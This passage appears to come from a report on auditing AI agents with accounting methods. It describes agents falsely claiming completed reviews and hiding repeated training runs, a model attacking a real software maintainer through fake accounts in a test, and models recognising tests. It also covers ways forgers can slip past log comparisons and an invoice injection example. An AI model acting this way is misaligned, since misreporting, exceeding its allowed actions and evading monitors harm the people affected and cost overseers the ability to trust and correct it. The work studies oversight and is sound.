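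For the alteration test, a script altered a copy of each of 115 records by removing a message, rewriting one or adding an event that never happened. The researchers refined the script until a Claude model that saw the original and the altered copy side by side picked the altered one only 57.5 percent of the time. The flag rates in the table therefore apply to fairly careful forgeries, and clumsier ones would presumably be easier to spot.

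Claude was the best examiner because it flagged few clean records, while Gemini caught more forgeries mainly by flagging more records of every kind. If one record in ten is altered, a flag from Claude raises the chance that a record is altered from 10 to about 51 percent, which is a good reason to investigate. If Claude doesn't flag the record, the chance falls only to about 5.7 percent, so the absence of a flag is weak evidence that the record is genuine.

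Omissions were especially hard to notice, and neither Claude nor DeepSeek could reliably tell them from honest records. When the researchers asked directly whether the false aider records were faithful accounts of the runs, Claude objected to all 14 records with an invented paragraph, but to only 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and to 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek objected to 8 of the records with a missing reply and to 11 of 14 honest ones. When Claude was asked only what had happened in the runs with an invented paragraph, it quoted the paragraph as the agent's own report all 14 times.

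### Checking the record against a second account

A reviewer can compare the system's own records with a second set from a separate source. A harness has to call the model and act on its environment, so Dai and colleagues built a second record from those two activities. A proxy, a program that relays messages, logged every request to the model and every reply. A separate monitor logged which programs started and which files changed. Both wrote to a ledger outside the harness, protected by a hash chain and an outside timestamp.

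The researchers then compared the two accounts mechanically in both directions. They classed items found only in the ledger as omissions, and items found only in the record as inventions or rewrites. Auditors make the same two comparisons to test completeness and occurrence, using dispatch notes or supplier invoices where the researchers used the ledger.

| Records tested | False or altered records found | Clean records flagged for inventions or rewrites |
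|---|---|---|
| Aider made to write falsely | 28 of 28 | none on 28 clean aider records |
| Claude runs, used to develop the rules | 98 of 115 | not comparable |
| DeepSeek runs | 109 of 115 | 1 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two harnesses added later | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

The GPT-5.5 results are the most convincing because the researchers set the rules before those records existed. For the DeepSeek runs, they added some exemptions after seeing the records. Without those exemptions, the method would have flagged 37 clean records instead of one.

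The zero for the first 84 GPT-5.5 runs excludes 15 records in which the search for omissions did report something, because in each case SWE-agent really had dropped a tool call. The rules were not too loose to find anything, since the method flagged all 199 clean records when the researchers compared them with ledgers from runs of different tasks.

If one record in ten is altered and the detection rate from the 84 runs holds, a clean result from this comparison would lower the chance of alteration to about 0.3 percent, compared with 5.7 percent for Claude. Just giving the AI examiners the ledger along with the record didn't help them name the fault, so the improvement came from comparing the two accounts line by line.

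The researchers also gave a model the rules and the ledger and asked it to add inventions that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded, because the ledger contained that sentence. After a one-line repair, the method caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 clean cline records that the original version had not flagged.

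In the hardest case, the researchers modified the mini-swe-agent harness to replace a failed test result with a pass before the result reached either the model or the record. The proxy's log therefore contained the false pass, but the other monitor had recorded the exit code, a number that indicates whether a program succeeded or failed. That monitor detected the substitution in all 11 runs where it occurred and raised no alarm in 14 ordinary runs.

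### Limits of the experiment

Five harnesses and fourteen short programming tasks are a narrow sample. The 140 clean records from the GPT-5.5 runs produced no false alarms. If the runs were independent, the true false-alarm rate would be below about 2 percent with 95 percent confidence, but they repeat the same fourteen tasks, so the uncertainty is greater.

The ledger also misses some things. One of the two undetected alterations in the 84-run test changed the last tool output of a run, which the harness never sends back to the model. The environment monitor records whether the program succeeded but not what it printed. The comparison also doesn't cover prompts written by the harness, so a forger who knew the rules could put made-up content there.

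The most important limitation for an auditor is that the operator ran the ledger. The ledger was outside the harness but still within the audited party, which includes the team that runs the agent. Dai and colleagues assume an honest operator, because an administrator could remove the protections and rewrite the ledger. A logging service, like Wirecard's trustee, can be a separate entity and still answer to the audited party.

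They partly solved this by obtaining the model provider's own copies of the calls. All 708 copies for the 84 runs matched the ledger exactly, and the comparison gave the same results when it used those copies instead of the ledger. The provider is an independent source of records when a bank runs an agent on another company's model, but not when an AI company examines its own agent.

### The costs of a second writer

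Recording an agent's actions adds little delay. The logging proxy added about 1.2 milliseconds to a typical call. Aegis, a tool that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run, decides whether to allow them and signs a record of each, added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in tests reported by Nian and colleagues. A model often takes between one and thirty seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice either delay. Some of the same researchers built Aegis, and an independent test would be better evidence, but the delay would matter only if they had badly underestimated it. The storage required is also manageable. The necessary data took up 1.08 times as much space as the original records, although the experimental system used 2.78 times as much because it kept repeated copies.

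Privacy is a more serious drawback. A complete log of what passes between a harness and a model may include medical notes, passwords and customers' addresses, and a second copy creates another place they could be stolen from. Zhao recommends that the second writer keep only the fields the decision rule needs, with limits on access and retention. For the external-email claim, the recipient, time and attachment hash would mostly be enough, without the text of the emails.

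The experiment's comparison needs more than that because it matches messages word for word. A second writer could store a hash of each message instead of the text, but a small difference in formatting would then look like an alteration. Hashes also hide short items poorly, because someone could recover a phone number by hashing every possible number until one matched. Nian and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with data-protection rules and leave open which privacy methods would keep the records good enough for an audit.

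Retention limits can make a good record useless. If a company deletes its gateway log after 30 days and a customer complains after 60, the reviewer has to rely on the agent's own account. The provider's copies in the experiment were available partly because the researchers collected them within 24 hours. Even then, for the two harnesses added later, the provider returned only 72 and 74 percent of the calls. A company should base the retention period on how long after an action someone might dispute it, and keep less detail if that period is long.

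An agent can also act by a route that the second writer doesn't record. A mail gateway won't record a file that the agent uploads to a website, and a log of tool calls may show that the agent started a script but not the fifty messages the script sent. In the 84 runs, the researchers closed such routes by letting each harness reach the outside world only through the logging proxy, and they recorded no successful connection by any other path.

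That was a closed test system, while an office agent may have a web browser, several accounts and access to other companies' services. Zhao accepts that no log can rule out activity that bypassed every recorded path. But a reviewer can test the barrier, for example by trying to send a message from the agent's machine without using the gateway. The reviewer should repeat the test whenever the team gives the agent a new tool, since a tool with its own internet connection may open an unrecorded route.

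## What an agent says about itself and how it acts when tested

When there is no second record of what an agent did, a reviewer can still ask the agent, or give it a task and watch. Auditors do the same with a company's staff and call the two procedures inquiry and observation. Both take little effort, and the auditing standards explicitly limit what they can prove.

### Why auditors don't stop at asking and watching

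Answers from company staff can reveal a misstatement but ordinarily can't rule one out. Under the PCAOB's AS 1105.17, they also aren't enough alone to show that a control works. An answer therefore tends to count for more when it is unfavorable to the company.

Suppose the auditor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the wholesaler's clerk skips the monthly comparison of ledger and bank statement. When asked, a clerk who does the comparison says so 98 percent of the time, and one who skips it still claims to do it 80 percent of the time. A "yes" lowers the chance that the clerk skips it only from 20 to about 17 percent, while a "no" raises it to about 71 percent.

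Auditors usually look for corroboration, such as the dated comparisons the clerk saved. They may also ask for a written representation confirming what someone said. This records the exact wording and makes a person responsible for it, but it is still the company's own claim.

Observation shows only what happens during the visit, and the visit may change what people do. Auditors can arrive unannounced, and the fraud standard, ISA 240, requires them to make some procedures unpredictable. They can also reperform the control by redoing the July comparison from the original records. This checks the work itself, so the clerk's behaviour in front of an auditor matters much less.

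### Final reports

An agent's closing message is like a clerk's answer to an auditor. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compared such messages with what the agents had read. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a software team's backlog or the code of a payments service. Each set was small enough for the model to take in at once. A file counted as touched if the model saw even one line found only in that file. The researchers also planted defects to see which the agents would report.

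In 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9 percent), the agent left at least one file untouched.

| What the agent did | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | 32.4% |
| Left files untouched and admitted it | 152 | 76.8% |
| Left files untouched and didn't mention it | 213 | 42.0% |
| Left files untouched and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58.2% |

Even if all 366 agents that touched every file claimed a complete review, that claim would have been true in only 47 percent of cases (366 of 775). Agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their users knew to look further.

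These rates come from demanding tasks. The researchers developed the scenarios mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The problem seems to be less frequent in ordinary work, but still common. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) sampled 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents and found that 162 (37 percent) contained at least one claim that the records contradicted or didn't support.

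In one case, an agent reported that its change "ensures tables exist" in a database. The agent had edited the code, but its routine threw away every instruction it was supposed to run, so the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

Corroboration works fairly well here. Yang and colleagues built a detector, based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim with the earlier records. Its F1 score, averaged over faithful and unfaithful reports, was 93 percent, about 13 points higher than when the same model was simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The detector depends on those records, so it can't correct for anything the harness didn't log.

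Agents' admissions seem more reliable than their claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents had to build or improve other agents. The records contradicted nine final reports, all of which claimed completion, but none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. Because 21 is a small sample, up to 13 percent of such admissions could be wrong by the earlier sampling formula. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward reports that look successful, though they didn't test this. If they are right, an admission of failure goes against the agent's training, just as the sales manager's admission about returned bicycles went against the manager's interests.

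A report can also mislead without containing a false sentence. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had never seen. Both models' write-ups implied success, but Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Fable 5's brought no improvement.

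The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by chance more likely. If a useless method's scores follow a normal distribution, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the true mean. Sol's write-up didn't mention the repeats, and Fable 5's mentioned them only in passing. A reader could have checked every number in the write-ups without discovering the problem. The models were more candid in the transcripts, where Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints".

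### Stated reasons and visible reasoning

That remark came from text the model wrote while working. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and researchers call this text a chain of thought. The model generates it in the same way as its final report, and something other than the written reasoning may have driven the answer.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) offers a useful definition. Let P be the prompt, C the reasoning and A the answer. The reasoning is faithful if the prompt affects the answer through the reasoning:

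P → C → A

A model's written reasoning is unfaithful if the prompt affects the answer through a shortcut that bypasses that reasoning. A researcher can look for a shortcut by changing the reasoning. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the model probably didn't need it to reach the answer.

In most experiments, researchers look for shortcuts by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a remark that points to one of the answers. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the model's reasoning mentions the hint. In a 2025 experiment cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), the rate at which reasoning models disclosed using the hint was often below 20 percent.

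The models in that experiment are now old, and comparable figures for newer ones are scarce. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests, although one outside study covered 18 frontier models. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that faithfulness depends on the task as well as the model, so a result from multiple-choice questions may not hold for an agent repairing software.

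Other evidence supports reading the reasoning. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reviews earlier work and reports that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to perform the task. It also describes "performative" reasoning, in which a model keeps writing long after it has settled on an answer. Reasoning about a hard problem therefore probably deserves more trust than reasoning about an easy one.

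*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that reasoning text is not an adequate explanation without additional verification, which is close to the PCAOB's position on inquiry. One way to verify a stated reason is to change the circumstances and run the agent again, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) does. For example, if an agent refuses a refund and gives a missing receipt as its reason, the reviewer can add a receipt and rerun the case. If the agent still refuses, the missing receipt was not the whole reason. The paper also reports cases in which the reasoning leaves out important parts of the decision, which a reviewer who tests only the stated reasons could miss.

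### When answers and actions disagree

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research organisation, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on a hacking exercise. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but it also had access to the real internet. It took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. UK AISI reports that no real-world harm resulted.

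The model had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether better information would have stopped it. They returned to the point just before it submitted the code and edited the summary of earlier work that the agent carries forward in long tasks, adding evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the agent continue, with simulated tools, or asked it about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

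After about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

All of the other six models in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5 also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

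An auditor would know that a clerk can recite the rule that invoices need two signatures and still pay them with only one. Similarly, an agent's ability to state a company's rules when questioned is weak evidence that it will follow them during a long task.

The reasoning text was informative, but a reader could not take it at face value. Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Errors that all favor one conclusion suggest bias, as they do in a manager's estimates.

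Plausible excuses could also mislead someone who monitors an agent by reading its reasoning. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a similar incident for this reason. But they also consider the reasoning text crucial to understanding what had happened. It seems right to use the text as a source of leads that a reviewer then checks against the agent's actions.

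### Models that recognise a test

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the July incident was a fluke. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise, and the main reason found in its reasoning when it didn't try.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
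| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but GPT-5.5's is less reassuring. If GPT-5.5 held back mainly because the attack was difficult, it might carry out an easier one.

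The Claude models released after Mythos 5 behaved much better than it did. Their reasoning also mentioned far more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5's reasoning mentioned this in only 2 percent of runs. The researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement came from better training and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree on this point.

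Counting remarks in the reasoning probably understates awareness. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified it as an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted some of those answers, so the true rate of awareness during the task could lie between the rate of remarks and 45 percent, or outside that range.

A model may also suspect that its surroundings are fake without suspecting that anyone is judging its conduct. It can then behave worse in a test than it would in real use, because attacking an imaginary person seems harmless. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89 percent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which makes its 32 percent result hard to interpret.

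Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model suspects a simulation. The July incident supports this recommendation, since Mythos 5 treated a real person as simulated. Some models also state during ordinary use that they are in a simulation, so a reviewer can't assume that models will suspect one only during tests.

### What a clean result supports

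The earlier sampling formula shows how much test awareness weakens a clean result. Suppose an agent would break a rule in a share p of real tasks, but recognises a share a of tests and always behaves well in those. If recognition is unrelated to whether the agent would otherwise break the rule, each test reveals a violation with probability (1 − a)p. After n runs without a violation, the 95 percent upper limit on p is roughly

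3 ÷ [n × (1 − a)]

With 300 clean runs, the limit is 1 percent if the agent never recognises a test and 10 percent if it recognises nine in ten. If it recognises every test, the results set no limit. The formula may also set the limit too low, because situations that tempt an agent to misbehave are often the ones that look most like tests.

Discarding the runs in which the model mentioned a test doesn't solve this, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The clean runs still show that the agent can follow the rule and does so under test conditions. This is useful because an agent that fails even then is clearly not ready for use.

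UK AISI found no sabotage by three Claude models asked to help with safety research. It called this "encouraging initial evidence" but warned that a sophisticated model might sabotage the work only when confident of success. In a later round, when sabotage was already under way, Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7 percent of cases and Opus 4.7 never did. UK AISI again advised caution, citing models' growing awareness of being tested and the limited range of misbehaviour it had covered.

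### Surprise tests and evidence from deployment

A test that looks like ordinary work is the closest thing to an unannounced visit. Smyth and colleagues ran most models in the software that customers use and avoided wording that suggested a test. They acknowledge that some models may still have noticed they were being tested, in which case the real rate of false claims could be higher than they measured.

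Records of real use largely avoid this problem. The developers in Yang and colleagues' study wanted working software, so their agents had little reason to suspect a test. But nobody had planted known defects in those projects, and the researchers couldn't determine whether 16 further reports were within the scope of the study. Serious violations may also be so rare that a reviewer has to search an enormous number of records to find one.

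Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests that found three incidents where Claude had gained unauthorised access to real systems. The search missed a set of transcripts from runs with internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, used Claude to review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found nothing else as severe.

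The first search had the same completeness problem as a test that starts from the supplier ledger. Even the larger search covered mainly tests and training runs, so it is not evidence about customers' use.

Where possible, a company should measure the same behaviour in tests and in deployment. If an agent makes false claims in 5 percent of tests and 6 percent of comparable real tasks, test awareness is probably not distorting the result much. If the rate in real tasks is 30 percent, the company should stop relying on the test.

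### Rerunning an agent and questioning a person

Reperformance is the best way to check many of an agent's claims. If an agent reports that all tests pass, the reviewer can run the tests on the finished code without relying on the agent's honesty. This doesn't work for a claim about what the agent did in the past, such as that it read every file.

Running the agent again to check those claims differs from an auditor redoing a clerk's work, because the agent is repeating its own work and may act differently the next time. Across 100 runs on Smyth and colleagues' tasks, Claude Fable 5 touched every file in 47, admitted a gap in 13 and falsely claimed a complete review in 39. A rerun that reads every file therefore proves little about an earlier run. Many reruns show how often the agent behaves in a certain way, which is usually more useful for deciding whether to keep using it.

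A reviewer can start an agent 25 times from the same saved state, and can change one fact in its instructions to see what difference that makes. An auditor can't do this with a clerk, who would remember the first attempt. The estimates are still rough. If the 25 samples were independent, the 3 attacks among them would be consistent with a true attack rate between about 3 and 31 percent.

The copy must also resemble the original situation. Järviniemi and colleagues had to simulate the tools, and they left GPT-6 Astra out of the replay results because it suspected a simulation too often. A company that wants to be able to do reruns has to keep the starting state and access to the same version of the model. Whoever does the reruns should report all of them, since Epoch AI's experiment showed how easily selecting the best ones can mislead.

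If an agent answers the same question 25 times, its answers are not 25 independent pieces of evidence. The agent also may not remember what happened. If someone asks it a week later why it sent an email, it may have only the stored record to go on, and in that case its answer is another interpretation of that record.

The comparison with staff is weakest on accountability. A finance director who signs a false representation can lose a job or a professional licence, or go to prison, and this gives the signature some of its value. An agent faces none of these consequences. Its developers can retrain it, but that doesn't make its earlier statement enforceable. A reviewer who needs a representation should get it from the people who run the agent, and ask how they checked it before signing.

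## When the reviewer is also an AI

People who run an AI agent often use another AI system to check its work, and auditors have begun using AI to check companies' documents. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *How AI is transforming the audit*, auditors already use generative AI to summarise contracts, draft memos and find relevant passages in large sets of documents. The Controllers Council's *Why Audit Firms Are Rewriting the Role of the Modern Accountant* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that firms are cutting back human work on routine tests of payroll and revenue contracts as they rely more on AI agents. Auditors who use these tools must decide when the output counts as evidence and how much a second AI opinion adds to the first.

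### Rules for auditors who use AI

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* in March 2026. The guidance divides the risks to audit quality into three categories.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deficient output | The tool produces a poor result | A summary of board minutes leaves out a dispute with the bank |
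| Misuse of output | The auditor misreads a good result or uses it wrongly | The auditor treats a search for leases as a full summary of the contracts |
| Non-compliant methodology | The audit firm's own method falls short of the standards | The firm overestimates how well the tool finds risky contracts, and tests too few |

A language model can invent, omit or distort information, reason badly, or contradict itself. In an agent that works in several steps, a small early error can grow as later steps build on it.

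The FRC describes four safeguards: careful design of the tool, testing before release, training and rules for staff, and human review. Firms may rely less on one if another is strong, so a tool that does well in testing may need less human review. This is sensible as long as the tool in use is the one that was tested. The FRC therefore suggests monitoring tools after release and considering retesting them when an update materially changes their performance.

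People remain responsible for the audit when an AI reviews the work. Under ISA 220, the partner who leads the audit has overall responsibility for its quality. The Journal of Accountancy similarly advises people to review an AI tool's output and take responsibility for it, much as they do for the work of junior staff. Ghanem and Al-Bander would let AI systems gather evidence but would require the audit opinion to be issued by a named person who has the authority to withhold it.

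International guidance is still incomplete. The IAASB is preparing four guides on how audit firms should manage the quality of AI-enabled tools. It expected to approve the first, on shared concepts, in October 2026 and the second, on what firms should do before releasing a tool to their auditors, in December. It aims to approve the whole series by June 2027.

### Pointers and evidence

An auditor can use AI output to decide where to look, or can rely on it to support a conclusion. In the FRC's example of the first use, a tool summarises a year of board minutes and cites the passage behind each statement. The auditor must still read the minutes, because they are the evidence.

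Reading the minutes is still necessary, even with citations, because following the citations back can expose an invented statement but not a missing one. A test that starts from the ledger has the same limit, since it can find invented entries but not transactions that were never recorded.

The FRC's other example is less clear-cut. A tool reads all of a company's revenue contracts, scores each for signs of risk such as refund terms, and selects those that score above a threshold. The auditor tests the selected contracts but doesn't check the tool's score for every contract.

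Suppose the bicycle wholesaler has 600 contracts with shops, and a tool picks out 40 that seem to let the shop return unsold bicycles. The auditor reads those 40, so the evidence about them is the contracts themselves. But if the auditor concludes that the other 560 contain no right of return, the evidence is that the tool didn't flag them, and the auditor needs to know how often it misses such a clause. As with the earlier sample of 60 payments, if the auditor reads a random 60 of the 560 and finds no such clause, up to about 4.9 percent of the 560, or 27 contracts, could still contain one.

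When an auditor relies on a tool's output as evidence, the FRC expects the auditor to evaluate the quantity and quality of the evidence as a whole, not just the output's reliability. It also accepts that an imperfect tool may be better than the alternative. For example, a random sample of 50 from 600 contracts has about an 8 percent chance of including a particular contract. A tool that reads all 600 and catches nine in ten return clauses has a 90 percent chance of finding the clause in that contract. But the FRC cautions that a tool covering every item may give weaker evidence about each one than an auditor's own test would.

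### Three kinds of independence

The FRC suggests, among other safeguards, having one language model review another's work. It adds that a model can even usefully review its own earlier output if the prompt gives it different priorities. Either kind of review helps less if the reviewer makes the same mistakes.

Professional codes define independence mainly in terms of personal and financial ties. Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that a review of an AI agent needs a grade from 0 to 3 on each of three axes: who controls the reviewer, which components it shares with the reviewed system, and who could have altered the evidence. The evidence grades are the ones described earlier for run records, and the table shows the grades for the other two axes.

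| Grade | Who controls the reviewer | What the reviewer shares with the reviewed system |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or the people who run it | The same model family, prompts, safeguards, tools and hosting |
| 1 | Another team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but some of the same tools, safeguards or hosting |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | At most a cloud provider |
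| 3 | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays | No AI model, and a separate route to the data |

On this scale, the ordinary audit of a company's accounts gets a 2 for control, because the company pays its auditor.

Shared components can make both systems fail on the same case. Suppose a supplier hides a sentence in an invoice telling any AI that reads it not to report a duplicate payment. If the wholesaler's bookkeeping agent follows the instruction, an auditing agent built on the same model may well follow it too. A simple program that compares invoice numbers and amounts would not be affected by the sentence, but it could still miss the duplicate if it got its data through the same faulty connection as the bookkeeping agent.

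If a supplier won't disclose which model its product uses, Ghanem and Al-Bander allow a grade of at most 1 for shared components. The overall grade is the lowest of the three grades. A regulator's auditor would therefore get an overall grade of 0 for using the audited agent's model to read that agent's account of itself.

### How much a second reviewer adds

Suppose the agent and its reviewer each miss a given fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. At ρ = 0 the misses are unrelated, and at ρ = 1 the two always miss the same faults. The chance that both miss is

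p² + ρp(1 − p)

If the agent and the reviewer each miss a fault with probability p = 0.2, the chance that both miss it is 4 percent when ρ = 0 and 12 percent when ρ = 0.5. Out of 1,000 faults, the agent would miss 200. An independent reviewer would catch 160 of those, a reviewer with ρ = 0.5 would catch 80, and one with ρ = 1 would catch none.

For a panel of n reviewers with the same correlation between each pair, the effective number of independent reviewers is

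n ÷ [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Nine reviewers at ρ = 0.5 count as 9 ÷ 5 = 1.8 independent reviewers. Adding more reviewers never raises this number above 1/ρ, which here is 2. The formula compares the variance of the panel's average with the variance of an average of independent reviewers, so it is a guide to the value of averaging or voting. It doesn't directly give the chance that every reviewer misses a particular fault.

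Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that a typical internal audit of an agent would find and report only 5.9 percent of the faults the agent missed, even among those that leave a trace in the logs. This figure depends on parameters they chose and is not a measurement. They assume that the agent misses 10 percent of faults, and that 90 percent of the misses by a reviewer from the same model family share a cause with the agent's. The reviewer then catches 9.9 percent of what the agent missed. They also assume that the internal team reports 60 percent of what the reviewer catches, which gives the 5.9 percent. Other assumptions they consider reasonable give 2.0 to 15.7 percent.

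### What panels of AI judges have shown

Researchers have measured these correlations in AI judges, which are models that grade answers or label data. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges.

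The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that a panel of judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94 percent. On the 319 questions where all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges. An auditor should therefore not treat approval of a document by nine AI reviewers as nearly conclusive.

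Larger panels have not done much better. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models counted as only 2.0 to 2.2 independent votes on whether an answer was right. When the task was instead to reproduce how a group of people had split between the possible answers, the same panels were worth 2.3 to 3.8 people.

Li and colleagues raised the accuracy of panels of five or seven models by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points when they replaced one or two of the most accurate models with individually weaker ones that made different mistakes. They chose and scored these panels on the same questions, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

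A panel can be useful even when its effective number is low. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product labels for online shops, estimates that 21 combinations of models and prompts gave about 2.6 effective votes. The panel still did better than any one of its judges.

The evidence is mixed on whether using another company's model as the reviewer makes much difference. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. If two reviewers each missed 20 percent of faults, those figures would mean that choosing the second from another family lowers the chance of both missing a fault from 12.5 to 9.4 percent, still well above the 4 percent for independent reviewers. Kohli found a much smaller difference between families, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies. The highest correlation, 0.60,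 was between Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Even when a second company's model catches more, that may just be because it is a better model. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) notes that its comparison of reviewers can't separate the effect of independence from that of capability.

These studies used short labelling and grading tasks, and the models Kohli tested are no longer the best available. Nobody has shown that the same correlations hold when an AI reviews the long record of an agent's run. But the results are consistent enough that an auditor should not assume independence without measuring it.

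An outside source may be more useful than another opinion. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an AI reviewer with no separate specification can only check code against itself, not against what the code was supposed to do. *JuryProbe* (2026) similarly uses outside sources for factual claims, estimating when a panel's judges are likely to share an error and having the at-risk approvals checked against source documents. For the wholesaler's invoices, giving one AI reviewer the warehouse's receiving reports would probably help more than giving nine reviewers only the invoices.

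### Judges that favour their own answers

A reviewer may also be biased towards work like its own. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 medical questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote them. For each answer, the researchers compared the rank from the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven, so that a model would not appear biased just because its answers were better.

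All eight models ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. If the other judges ranked an answer fourth on average, the model that wrote it would typically rank it at about 2.8. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The judges in the main experiment showed this bias even though they never saw the authors' names, so hiding names is not enough to prevent it. In a smaller test, showing the names reduced the bias slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. Ansari and colleagues suggest that the judges respond to style, formatting or ways of reasoning that resemble their own.

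Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so we don't yet know which judges were more accurate. A model might deserve the credit it gives itself if its answer includes an important fact that the other models don't know. That could explain part of the bias, but an auditor still shouldn't use a model as the only judge of its own work.

The bias extends to related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of older open-weight models in *Who Judges Matters*, and no judge evaluated its own answers. Judges gave answers from their own family 6.7 percentage points more support than judges from other families gave them.

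Awuni and colleagues also found that the judges changed their choice of winner 55.4 percent of the time when they saw the same two answers in the opposite order. A verdict that depends on the order is very weak evidence about the items being compared. Newer models may be steadier, but swapping the order is easy, and a reviewer should try it before relying on any AI judge that compares two items.

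Still, a model's review of its own work can be useful. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models were asked to look for vulnerabilities in 89 programs that they had written and that contained proven security flaws. They identified 70 as vulnerable. This supports the FRC's view that a new prompt can make a second look by the same model worthwhile. But all 89 programs were flawed, so a reviewer that flagged everything would have scored 100 percent. It also seems wise to start the review in a new session, because Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues found in *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) that models judge an action more leniently when the conversation implicitly presents it as their own.

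### Shared errors without shared components

Two reviewers with no shared components would still not be independent. In a 1986 experiment, the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson studied 27 versions of a program that people had written separately from the same specification. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Later theorists attributed this to some inputs being hard for everyone.

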